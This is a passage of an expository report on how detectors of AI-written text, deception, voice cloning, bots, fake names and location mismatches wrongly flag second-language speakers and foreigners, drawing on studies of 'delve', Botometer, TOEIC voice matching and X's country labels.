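Graham then changed his argument. He replied that formal language in emails and essays is usually a mistake, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT*. That may be good style advice, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the email.

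How good a clue "delve" was in 2024 depended on the kind of writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Combined use of the verb's four forms rose from about 1 per million words in 2020 to about 28 in early 2024. If people had kept using the word at the old rate, chatbots would account for about 96% of its uses in 2024, either directly or because authors had picked the word up from them. In a biomedical abstract, "delve" was therefore a strong clue that a chatbot had influenced the wording, though not that it had written the paper.

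The result is different for news writing. Ugwuanyi found that, in a large corpus of online news, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.7 times in 2023. By the same reasoning, about a third of the uses in 2023 would have appeared anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how often the phrase appears in emails to investors.

The word is also a weaker clue for any group that already liked it. Suppose that writers in one country used "delve" 10 times per million words before chatbots, and that chatbots added 27 uses per million, as in PubMed. About 27% of the uses would then be the writers' own, compared with 4% in PubMed. A reader who treated every "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT would be wrong about seven times as often with the first group.

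Nigerians describe the word as ordinary, but the corpus does not show that it is especially common in Nigeria. Ugwuanyi found the highest frequencies in Asia, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and lower ones in Nigeria and Ghana. These figures come from news sites and include the years after ChatGPT's release, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly journalists in each country adopted chatbots. Even so, if the word is most common in Asian English, readers who treat it as a sign of AI writing may wrongly suspect many people outside Africa too.

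### Why chatbots favour such words

Many people attribute chatbots' word choices to the workers who help train them. After a language model has learned to predict text, companies ask people to compare pairs of its answers, then train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Much of this work goes to people in poorer countries where English is widely used. In April 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern argued that "delve" was much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, and that chatbots had learned it from such workers. He worried about the consequence for Africans: "If AI-ese sounds like African English, then African English sounds like AI-ese."

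This explanation has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that human feedback makes models overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward found some support for it by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with feedback training and one without. They measured average surprise, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. Human-written abstracts were fairly predictable to both versions, but average surprise was lower for the trained version, at 1.05 compared with 1.62. The difference was larger for ChatGPT's abstracts, which are full of the overused words, at 0.89 compared with 1.63. The two versions also differ in other parts of their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

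Juzek and Ward (2025) later tested the preference directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They identified words, such as "nuanced" and "underscore", that a feedback-trained Llama model used much more than the version without that training. They then recruited 400 people from poorer countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts on the same topic, one containing many of the words and the other few. After excluding careless participants, they found that 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the words. This preference is barely visible in any one person's choices, but training a model on many such comparisons could lead it to overuse the words.

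The second part of the explanation, that the words come from the workers' own English, has much less support. The 2025 experiment included nobody from Britain or the US, so it cannot show whether African raters like these words more than others do. It also left out abstracts containing "delve" or any of 20 other notorious words, because participants might already distrust those words. In the 2024 study, Juzek and Ward looked for 21 overused words in a collection of national varieties of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. That check was also weak, because the collection had only about a million words of text for most varieties, enough for a handful of uses of "delve" at most.

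The raters' working conditions may matter more than their nationality. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who judge unfamiliar text in a hurry may treat scholarly words as a sign of quality. If so, the words that now make readers suspect cheating spread because raters associated them with good writing.

### How quickly a word list goes out of date

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, analysed abstracts of scientific preprints and found that "delve" became rarer soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often, kept becoming more common. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Authors may have deleted the word from chatbot drafts, and newer models may use it less.

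Either way, people who use chatbots carefully now avoid the word, while those who learned it at school may have no reason to. So the remaining uses should increasingly come from people who wrote the word themselves. This is an inference worth testing on texts whose authorship is known.

*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that use of "underscore" was still rising in 2025, and suggests that some authors, especially in non-English-speaking countries, may have picked up such words from chatbots or recent papers. Someone who writes "underscore" without AI help in 2026 may be using vocabulary that is now normal in their field.

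Researchers can still use word counts to estimate how much chatbots have changed a large body of writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes an analysis that did this for more than 15 million PubMed abstracts without judging who wrote any particular one. Readers who judge a single text can be wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, found that some reviewers called books from 2018 and 2019 AI-written.

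### The same writing under different names

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) tested whether readers respond to the writer's identity as well as to word choice. Americans assessed the profiles of fictional freelance writers. Each profile had a name, a photograph and a press release of 300 to 400 words. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and replacing common words with rarer ones. For example, "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers".

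In the experiment on nationality, 272 participants each assessed four profiles, two with East Asian names and photographs (Jun Liu and Fai Zhang) and two with White American ones (Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer). In each pair, one profile came with an ordinary press release and the other with one in the AI-like style. Participants rated the text's quality, how likely AI was to have written it, and how likely they would be to hire the writer. Two other experiments, with 334 participants each, compared men with women and White men with Black men. The table shows how often participants thought that AI had definitely or probably written the text.

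| Comparison | Suspected of AI use | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian and White American men | 42.0% and 35.1% | 0.029 |
| White men and White women | 42.2% and 35.3% | 0.037 |
| White men and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | 0.405 |

The gap of seven percentage points between East Asian and White American writers was no longer significant when the researchers added writing style to the analysis (p = 0.261). Style could not have caused the gap, because every participant saw both styles under both kinds of name. The result more likely changed because the second analysis also allowed the gap to differ between styles. In such a model, the figure for nationality usually describes the gap within one style, so it is estimated from half of the judgements and is less precise.

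A better reason for caution is that participants suspected the same two White men's names 42.2% of the time in the first experiment, 40.2% in the second and 35.1% in the third. That variation is as large as the nationality gap. Participants may have judged the men against whoever else they saw, or the differences may be mostly noise. The experiments therefore provide modest evidence that an East Asian name raises suspicion, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

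Kadoma and colleagues suggest that participants may have suspected East Asian writers of using AI because they assumed these writers were not native speakers and needed help, or because they associated Asians with technology. The association with technology would also fit participants' greater suspicion of men than of women, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Nationality made no significant difference to ratings of quality (p = 0.943) or willingness to hire (p = 0.982). But these analyses compared writers whom participants suspected equally, so they leave out any harm caused by suspicion. Suspicion lowered hiring scores for everyone, from an average of about 75 out of 100 for writers whom participants thought innocent to about 40 for those they suspected most. If seven more East Asian writers in every hundred went from least to most suspected, the average score for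 East Asian writers would fall by about 2.4 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a difference, but it might matter to a freelancer who applies for hundreds of jobs.

The hiring decisions were hypothetical. The researchers also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, which probably made the participants more suspicious than a typical client. Only a test with real clients could show how much work freelancers lose.

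Reports from schools point to a racial difference that the experiment did not find. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a survey in which about twice as many Black as white or Latino teenagers in the US reported being falsely accused of using AI. The survey relies on self-reports, and the accusations could have come from detectors, teachers or both. Teachers also know their pupils, so they may act on expectations that strangers reading a press release do not have.

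### Readers who can tell

These suspicions matter more because most readers are not good at recognising machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly identified AI-written self-descriptions only 50–52% of the time. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues found in *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024) that neither 89 trainee teachers nor 200 experienced ones could pick out ChatGPT's texts among student essays. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, includes a study in which eight spine surgeons could not tell real personal statements from generated ones.

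In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found an important exception among people who often use chatbots for writing. They paid nine people to read English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by AI. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. The other five often used chatbots for editing and other writing work. They read 300 articles, some of which a program had paraphrased or disguised, and their majority vote was wrong on only one, an AI text they took for human.

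The inexperienced readers treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, the mistake Nigerians accused Graham of making. The experienced readers knew the words and sentence patterns that chatbots overuse, and noticed when a text was dull or vaguely optimistic.

The vote is much more reliable than any one of the five readers. Individually, they wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of the human articles. In one round, a reader flagged 30% of them, and in another, a reader missed every disguised AI article. An editor who reads submissions alone would perform more like one of these readers than like the vote. With only 150 human articles in the test, even the vote's true false positive rate could be as high as about 2%.

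More importantly, this test did not include second-language writers as a group. All nine readers described themselves as native English speakers, and the human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The result therefore shows that experienced readers rarely mistake professional American journalism for AI, but not how often they make that mistake with learners' essays or Nigerian business emails.

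The readers' skill might carry over to second-language writing, since someone who looks for specific chatbot habits has less reason to react to unfamiliar English. But the readers treated words such as "crucial" as clues, and learners can pick them up from textbooks, published papers or chatbots. Researchers could test this by showing the same readers a mix of machine-written essays and essays that second-language writers from several countries wrote before 2022, then counting the wrong flags for each group.

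### When good English looks suspicious

Language teachers' experience of second-language writing can create a different problem. In *Who wrote this essay* (2023), six lecturers in English as a second language in Cyprus assessed whether AI had written any of four advanced essays. They tended to treat mistakes as the sign of a second-language writer. *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students’ Assignments?*, from the English-language teachers' association TESOL, describes the same habit and puts teachers' accuracy at about 70% at best.

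A teacher who takes mistakes as a sign of human writing will trust students who make them and suspect those who have improved. Similarly, the detector's scores rose when Smirnov corrected the grammar of learners' essays. Looking for mistakes is also a poor test for cheating, because a student can ask a chatbot to include a few.

*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* mentions an extreme case of this reasoning that went to court. The Technical University of Munich rejected a master's applicant's English essay as "too well written", which it took as strong evidence of AI, and the court upheld the decision. Good English may be surprising from a particular applicant, but a university that has no earlier sample of the person's writing is relying on what it expects of applicants in general.

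### Lie detection in a second language

Listeners who try to detect lies face a similar problem and are not much better at it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements but recognised only 47% of the lies. This tendency to believe people whatever the evidence is called truth bias, and the opposite tendency is called lie bias. Both work like a detector's threshold. A judge who is more inclined to disbelieve one group can accuse far more honest people in it, even if equally bad at telling lies from truth in both.

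Da Silva and Leach (2013), in *Detecting deception in second-language speakers*, showed 51 judges videos of 30 people who were either lying or telling the truth. Some spoke English as their first language and others as their second. The judges tended to think that the native speakers were telling the truth and the second-language speakers were lying. This is worrying for police and immigration interviews, but the sample was small. If the speakers were divided evenly by language and honesty, each group had only seven or eight people, so a few unconvincing individuals could have affected the result.

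Later studies compared speakers by how well they spoke the language. *You must be lying because I don't understand you* (Elliott and Leach, 2016) compared native English speakers with advanced, intermediate and beginner speakers. Judges were worst at telling lies from truth when they watched beginners, and they were less inclined to believe non-native speakers than native ones. Woolridge and colleagues (2023) found a less regular pattern, in which judges believed beginners more than intermediate speakers.

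The usual explanation is that speaking a second language produces the behaviour people expect of liars. Speakers pause and correct themselves while they search for words, and they leave out details they don't know how to express. Listeners may interpret the pauses as invention and the missing details as evasion. Research on cues to deception has found that liars do tend to give somewhat fewer details, so detail has some predictive value among people who speak equally well. But differences in detail between a native speaker and a learner mostly reflect vocabulary.

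This could also explain the finding about beginners. When someone can barely speak English, listeners can easily attribute the pauses to that. An intermediate speaker sounds competent enough that a pause seems to need another explanation. If that is right, the people most at risk of being wrongly disbelieved are those who speak well enough to do without an interpreter but not well enough to sound at ease. Philosophers would call this testimonial injustice if the disbelief comes from prejudice, but listeners could make this mistake without any hostility towards foreigners.

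### Does an accent alone reduce belief?

In lie-detection studies, second-language speakers differ from native speakers in accent, fluency and what they say. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tried to isolate the effect of accent. They had native speakers and people with mild or heavy accents read trivia aloud, such as the claim that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can. Participants marked how true each statement seemed on a 14-centimetre line. The researchers told them that the speakers were only reading statements someone else had written, so a speaker's knowledge or honesty should not have mattered.

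The average truth rating was 7.5 for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed this to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. They argued that accented speech takes more effort to understand, and that listeners mistake the effort for doubt about the statement. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the study was about this effect, and participants corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

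Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, did not reproduce the finding, and neither did Stocker (2017) in a Swiss study, *The impact of foreign accent on credibility*. But Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021), in *Exposing individuals to foreign accent increases their trust in what nonnative speakers say*, found that British listeners were less likely to believe statements in a Polish accent, and that hearing the accent beforehand reduced the difference.

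The original effect was small, about half a centimetre on a 14-centimetre line, so a study with few participants could miss it even if it is real. It may also depend on how hard the accent is for the audience to understand, which would explain why results differ between countries and why practice helps. The evidence does not show that people generally disbelieve foreign accents. It also does not show that accents are harmless in a police interview, because people judging trivia that a speaker only reads out have no reason to wonder about the speaker's motives.

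### Detectors of cloned voices

Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and companies sell detectors that estimate whether a recording is synthetic. Like trained text detectors, they learn from labelled examples, so their accuracy depends on the accents and languages in those examples. Researchers have often trained these detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark of English speech. A detector trained on few genuine recordings of people with a Vietnamese accent, for example, may treat their rhythm or vowels as signs of synthetic speech.

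In *FairSSD*, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors on more than 900,000 recordings and found that most were biased by gender, age and accent. In *Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?*, Marek, Kawa and Syga (2024) found that performance varied considerably between languages and that detectors trained only on English did worse. Adding examples in the target language helped, and ETS reported a similar result for essays by its own examinees.

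Switching to human listeners would not solve the problem. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai and colleagues (2023) asked 529 people to pick out synthetic speech in English or Mandarin, and participants were right 73% of the time in both languages. The study did not compare accents, so it does not show how often listeners suspect a genuine speaker with a foreign accent.

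### Voice recognition and the TOEIC accusations

Foreign students in Britain have already lost their visas because of voice recognition. The software looked for impostors, not synthetic voices, but the dispute shows what happens when people have to respond to a machine's judgement of their speech. The British government once accepted TOEIC, an English test from ETS, from students applying for visas. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of organised cheating, including stand-ins who took the spoken test for candidates.

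ETS then searched its recordings for the same voice under different candidates' names. When the software found a match, two trained listeners checked it, and if both agreed, ETS declared the result invalid. It labelled other results questionable, mainly because they came from centres with many invalid tests. *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests*, a report by Britain's public spending watchdog (National Audit Office, 2019), found that ETS had classed 58% of 58,459 British tests as invalid and 39% as questionable, leaving only 3% in neither group. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, refused or cancelled thousands of visas.

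The audit office accepted that cheating had been widespread, but criticised the Home Office for doing too little to protect people who had not cheated. It could not say how many innocent people there were. Peter French, an expert in forensic speech analysis, estimated that fewer than 1% of the matches were false, provided that the TOEIC recordings resembled those on which ETS had tested its software. If the software was worse at distinguishing people who shared an accent, it would make more errors in a test taken by many students from the same few countries, but the candidates had little chance to check this.

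A correct voice match could still implicate an innocent candidate, because it shows only that two recordings contain the same voice. If a test centre attached a stand-in's recording to an honest candidate's file, the software and both listeners could be right about the voice and the accusation would still be false. Candidates raised this possibility in court.

Immigration tribunals have differed on how much the evidence proves. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal criticised its many weaknesses but still found it enough to require an answer from the accused. In 2022, in *DK and RK*, the same tribunal took a much more favourable view, holding that the evidence was amply sufficient to support an accusation unless the student had a convincing response. Students who took the test honestly in 2012 could therefore have to explain ten years later why a recording filed under their name contained somebody else's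 voice.

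## Names, language and location in account moderation and fraud screening

Social media companies and online shops often have to judge people who have not yet written or said much. At sign-up a company has a name, an email address and an internet connection, and later a language and a history of posts. Companies can catch careless fakes with these signals, but a determined deceiver can change most of them with little effort, while an honest person can't easily change a rare surname or the country they live in. Researchers have measured the resulting errors for one well-known bot detector and, less directly, for the country labels on X (formerly Twitter), but there are fewer figures for names.

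### Scoring a name by its letters

In 2013 Facebook, LinkedIn and Google+ all required members to use their real names, but many people ignored the rule. Some spammers generated names from random letters, and some ordinary users typed "asdf" to get through the form. *Using Naive Bayes to Detect Spammy Names in Social Networks* (Freeman, 2013) describes a classifier that LinkedIn built to find such accounts at registration, before they had sent any messages.

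A list of known names would not have worked, because more than a third of LinkedIn's accounts had a name that nobody else on the network had. The classifier instead breaks each name into overlapping groups of letters, with markers for the beginning (^) and the end ($). In groups of three, "David" becomes ^Da, Dav, avi, vid and id$. Freeman counted how often each group appeared in about 60 million accounts, some in good standing and others that LinkedIn's security team had flagged as fake or abusive. The score of a name is

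R = Σ log [p(group | genuine) / p(group | fake)],

added up over all its groups. Groups that are more common in genuine accounts raise the score, and the program flags the names with the lowest scores.

When a name contains a group that never appeared in the training data, the program counts that group as evidence of a fake account, because Freeman expected such rare groups to come mostly from spammers. In a validation set in which half of the accounts were fake, the fake accounts contributed between 76% and 87% of the unseen groups, depending on the length of the group.

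Suppose a network with few South African members trains a classifier of this kind. Each unseen group is three times as common in fake accounts as in genuine ones, which is slightly below Freeman's range, and each familiar group is 0.9 times as common. Multiplying these factors gives the effect of a name on the odds that its account is fake. The table compares David, the Zulu name Mxolisi and a string typed from neighbouring keys.

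| Name | Groups of three | Unseen groups | Odds of a fake multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mxolisi | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Sdfgh | 5 | 4 | 73 |

The unseen groups in Mxolisi are ^Mx, Mxo and xol. If more Zulu speakers had joined the network, these groups would be familiar and the factor would be about 0.5, slightly better than David's. The penalty therefore depends on who else has signed up. A cut-off of 50 would separate Mxolisi from random typing, but a genuine name with one more unseen group would exceed it.

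Freeman found that LinkedIn gained little accuracy, measured by AUC, from treating letter groups that were missing from the training data as suspicious. With groups of up to four letters, the rule made no noticeable difference. With groups of five, it raised the AUC from 0.843 to 0.849, and a refinement that breaks unseen groups into smaller ones raised it to 0.854. In the refined version, a single character missing from the training data can count against a name 16 times, but the data covered more than 8,000 characters, so few real names would contain a missing one.

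On a test set of about 98,000 accounts, half of them fake, the five-letter version gave a score below 0.05 to 33% of the fake accounts and 1.9% of the genuine ones. Freeman read all 928 low-scoring names labeled genuine and judged that 552 were spam the security team had missed. That leaves 376 wrong flags, or about 0.8% of genuine accounts.

Several kinds of real name recurred among these errors. Some people had entered their name twice, for example in Chinese characters and again in Latin letters. Others had swapped the first-name and last-name fields, which the classifier scores separately. People from countries where the family name comes first, such as China and Hungary, have an extra reason to swap them. Freeman proposed scoring each script separately and trying the two fields in both orders, but did not report how many wrong flags each cause produced or where the members came from.

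LinkedIn ran a lighter version of the classifier on new registrations in May 2013. By early July, LinkedIn had withdrawn 3.3% of the classifier's spam labels, compared with 7.0% of those from the older rules. Freeman calls these figures false positive rates, but they estimate the share of flags that were wrong. They are probably underestimates, because genuine people who gave up on LinkedIn after being flagged may never have asked for a review.

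A spammer can avoid this classifier by choosing an ordinary name, and most already had. The five-letter version gave 40% of the fake accounts a score above 0.95, which means almost certainly genuine. When Freeman checked 100 fake accounts with fairly high scores, only seven had names that looked wrong. LinkedIn's engineers explained in a talk, *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (@Scale, 2016), that a single fake account may have a believable name and profile, so the company also scores groups of accounts that share characteristics. As more spammers pick ordinary names, people whose real names are unusual will make up a growing share of the accounts that a name classifier flags.

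### Usernames that end in digits

Twitter automatically gave many new users a username made of a name and a long string of digits, such as John95197683. Many people treat such a username as a sign of a bot, an account run by software.

Beskow and Carley (2018) detected random-looking usernames to find bots on Twitter, then used those accounts as labelled examples to train other detectors. This method collects examples with little effort, but it labels any genuine user with a random-looking username as a bot. If the researchers then test a detector on accounts they labelled the same way, it will be scored as correct when it repeats these mistakes.

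The best evidence on how ordinary people use automatic handles as a cue comes from Botometer, a free service at Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed its logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Removing bulk requests left nearly 1.2 million checks of about 835,000 accounts. Of the checked accounts, 9.6% had an automatic handle, compared with 8.8% of a large sample of active accounts. Elmas concludes that an account's behaviour prompts people to check it more than its handle does.

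The digits matter in some episodes, however. Over four days in January 2023, people converged on 212 accounts, most with automatic handles, and 5 to 15 people checked each one on a single day. The overall figures may also hide an effect, because someone who is certain that John95197683 is a bot has no reason to look it up. Elmas considers this unlikely, because if the digits were such an obvious cue, the share of these handles among checked accounts would have been below the average. But if the digits made some people curious and others certain, the effects could cancel out.

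Botometer scores did not support most of these suspicions. Only 16.5% of the accounts scored 0.8 or more, which users conventionally take to indicate a bot, and 31.5% scored 0.2 or less. Suspicions were somewhat better founded when several people shared them. X later suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts.

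Botometer users disproportionately checked English-language accounts. English was the main language of 61.8% of the checked accounts but made up 33.7% of Twitter's traffic, while Japanese accounted for 1.4% of the checked accounts and 18.6% of the traffic. Botometer's website was in English, so this probably reflects who used it and whom they argued with, and is not evidence that people trust Japanese accounts more.

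A bot operator can easily give each account a handle without digits. Genuine users with digits in their handles accepted the default, perhaps because someone else had already taken their name.

### Bot detectors built on English

Botometer's score combined about a thousand features, including how often an account posted, whom it followed and what it wrote. The English score used some text features that make sense only for English, such as the emotions the words express, while the universal score left these out. A program that looks for English emotion words in a German post finds almost none, and may treat the writer like a bot that posts only links.

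Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested both scores every day for three months in 2019. For accounts that were clearly human, they used 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. For bots, they used 928 accounts, most of which openly described themselves as automated and posted in English, and 27 German-language bots. The table shows the AUC for each comparison.

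| Accounts compared | Universal score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians and 928 bots | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| German politicians and the same 928 bots | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| German politicians and 27 German bots | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The US and German comparisons in the top two rows use the same bots, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.77 must come from the politicians. Botometer rated German members of parliament as more bot-like than American ones even with the universal score, which ignores language, and the English score did slightly better in that comparison. English vocabulary therefore can't be the whole explanation.

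The researchers examined 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly rated as bots. Most were largely inactive, and only one showed any automation, which copied Facebook posts to Twitter. A detector trained on active accounts has little data for judging someone who rarely posts, and German politicians may have used Twitter less. The English score did worse than the universal one only on the German bots, and 27 bots are too few to be sure of that difference.

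The researchers simulated a population in which 15% of accounts were bots and applied a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study had used to count bots among the followers of German political parties. When they used the German politicians and the 928 bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots. These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged between 5% and 6% of the human accounts.

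The 76% depends heavily on the choice of bots. The test used hobbyists' bots that announce themselves, and a detector might catch more or fewer of the bots that pretend to be human. If it caught half of the bots at the same false positive rate, 39% of the flagged accounts would be human, which is still too many for a researcher who wants to count bots. The earlier study found that 9.9% of the parties' followers were bots. If Botometer misjudged German followers as often as German politicians, about half of those "bots" were people.

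The verdicts also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, compared with 0.6% of the American ones. A researcher who checked a German account only once might have classified it as a bot or a person depending on the day.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity, but the manual check of the 27 accounts did not support this. They also released a new version in 2020. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that it performed better overall but thought it still had too little training data in other languages.

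Botometer stopped working in its original form in mid-2023, when Twitter restricted access to its data. Its successor, Botometer X, mainly looks up old results. Its scores are based on data from before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from OSoMe, the Indiana group that runs it. Someone who checks an account today therefore gets a score based on how it looked more than three years ago, although Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* says users can submit newer data for scoring.

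Newer detectors have narrowed the language gap but not closed it. Ng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FATe of Bots*, surveyed 51 bot detectors from 2015 to 2024 and found that 84.3% used mainly English training data. They also tested BotBuster, a detector that its developers extended to many languages in 2025, on nine collections of hand-labelled accounts. It correctly classified 98.7% of the accounts that mostly posted in English and 96.9% of the others, so its error rate was more than twice as high for the second group.

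One of the nine results appears to be a copying mistake, because it repeats another collection's figures. Without it, accuracy for accounts in other languages is about 97.5%, and the error rate is still nearly double the rate for English. Ng and colleagues think their test overstates the detector's accuracy, since much of the non-English material was in widely used European languages. They also report only overall accuracy, which does not distinguish people flagged as bots from bots taken for people.

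Other work describes the same shortage of data. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that many models for languages other than English still rely on classifiers trained on English. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) detects bots from an account's history instead of its posts, which should make language matter less. But its data are English-language Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, so nobody yet knows how well the method works elsewhere.

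Ng and colleagues also collected 41 Reddit posts by people who said that Instagram, Facebook or Twitter had wrongly treated them as bots. Of the 30 who described consequences, 17 had lost access to their accounts or had trouble logging in. Nine mentioned an appeal, but five of them found no way to make one and four got no answer. People whose appeals work have little reason to post on Reddit, so these figures do not show how often appeals fail.

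The posts also don't show whether foreigners are worse off, because the researchers did not record the writers' language or country. The researchers suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that a detector trained on Western habits may mistake people in parts of Southeast Asia and Africa for automated accounts, because people there more often use social media collectively or to earn money.

A bot's operator can now use a language model to write fluent posts in whatever language a detector handles best. A person who posts in Tagalog or Hausa, or who rarely posts, would have to change how they use the platform to look more human to the detector.

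### From a connection to a country

Companies usually infer a person's location by looking up the IP address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. These databases contain mistakes, and Google lets people report when its products place their device in the wrong country, though a correction may take more than a month, according to its *Report IP problems* page. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server elsewhere, so the user appears to be where the server is. Companies can also use other evidence. X's *How to change your country settings* mentions GPS, nearby wireless networks and cell towers as ways to determine an account's country setting.

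Fraud rules often turn such data into points. Suppose a British online shop adds 30 points if the IP address and the payment card come from different countries, 20 if the phone number's prefix does not match the IP address's country, and 20 if the IP address belongs to a VPN. It refuses orders with 60 points or more. A Nigerian student in Leeds pays with a Nigerian card, gives the Nigerian phone number their family calls them on, and connects through the university's VPN. The shop refuses the order because it has 70 points. A thief who uses a stolen British card, a British phone number and somebody's home internet connection in Leeds gets no points.

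Each rule makes some sense, because stolen cards are often used far from their owners. But together the rules measure how many countries a person's life involves. The thief can match the card's country by buying a local connection and a SIM card, while the student would have to open a new bank account.

Blocking a whole country is simpler and harsher. If 2% of the orders from a country are fraudulent, a shop that refuses them all turns away 49 honest orders for every fraudulent one. Fraudsters can get around the block by connecting through another country, as can honest customers who know how, but the shop may treat a VPN as another warning sign.

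### X's country labels

On 22 November 2025, X began showing most users' locations publicly. The "About this account" section of a profile gives the country or region where the account is based, how it connects to X and how often it has changed its username. Axios (2025) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, called the feature an important first step towards "securing the integrity of the global town square". *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (Android Central) reports that experts cited by NBC News warned that such labels can backfire.

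X bases its account location label mainly on IP addresses. Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025) explains that X seems to keep a list of VPN addresses and warns readers that the location may be wrong if an account uses one. Users can show a region, such as Africa, instead of a country, but Human Rights Watch (2025) found no apparent way to hide the location entirely and warned that this endangers people who rely on anonymity. Someone who criticises their government from within the country must either let X show their region or use a VPN and carry a warning that may make them look like an impostor.

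Errors appeared within hours. X soon stopped showing the country where an account was created, which Bier said was wrong for some older accounts. Social Media Today explains that people had signed up through a VPN, or their devices had connected through servers in another region. Fortune (2025) reports that X placed Hank Green, an American author and YouTuber, in Japan. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that three NBC journalists found their labels showed places they had recently visited. X acknowledges in a disclaimer that recent travel can affect the result.

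X has claimed that the labels are 99.99% accurate, but another article in Fortune (2025) reports that nobody could verify this. The figure would mean one wrong label in 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with three errors among journalists at one news organisation. It may describe how often X matches an IP address to the right country, or what the company expected after repairs. Neither would measure how often the label matches where a person lives.

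The most serious accusation was against a man in Gaza. X labelled his account as connected via the United Kingdom's app store, and the Israeli government appears to have included him in a post denouncing "fake 'Gazan' accounts". He replied with a video of himself in front of tents and clotheslines, saying he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to take a master's degree in London. If he set up his phone's app store account while he was there, the label could be accurate even though the accusation was false. X had not defined "connected via", so readers could not tell whether it meant where he was, where he had registered or where he had bought an app.

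Others used the labels to discredit opponents. When X showed that one pro-Trump account was based in Turkey, the right-wing activist Laura Loomer presented this as proof that the Muslim Brotherhood was behind antisemitism and hostility to Trump's movement. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called the data "a convenient foil to dismiss any account that we disagree with".

The labels also exposed real impostors. X placed an account called @American in Pakistan and another, which presented itself as a patriotic American voice, in Eastern Europe. Michigan Public quotes two researchers, Renée DiResta and Darren Linvill, who think most of the people behind such accounts want money, since posts that anger Americans attract attention that earns it. Fortune found no evidence tying the exposed accounts to foreign governments.

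X suspended @American, but it also suspended a Nigeria-based Ivanka Trump fan account whose profile said it was not affiliated with her. X allows fan accounts, so it is unclear what rule this one broke. A Nigerian who openly runs a fan page about an American has not deceived anyone about their nationality.

Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies influence campaigns, made the most convincing use of the labels. Linvill and colleagues had long suspected that the Iranian government ran some accounts that posted about Scottish independence and appeared to belong to British citizens. One of these accounts was now labeled as connected through an Iranian Android app. The label added to an existing case, but without that case it would have fit an Iranian student in Glasgow equally well.

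### What a mismatch reveals

How often a contradictory label means deceit has to be measured. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the US and mentioned American politics in their profiles. X's label contradicted the claimed location for half of them and matched it for the other half.

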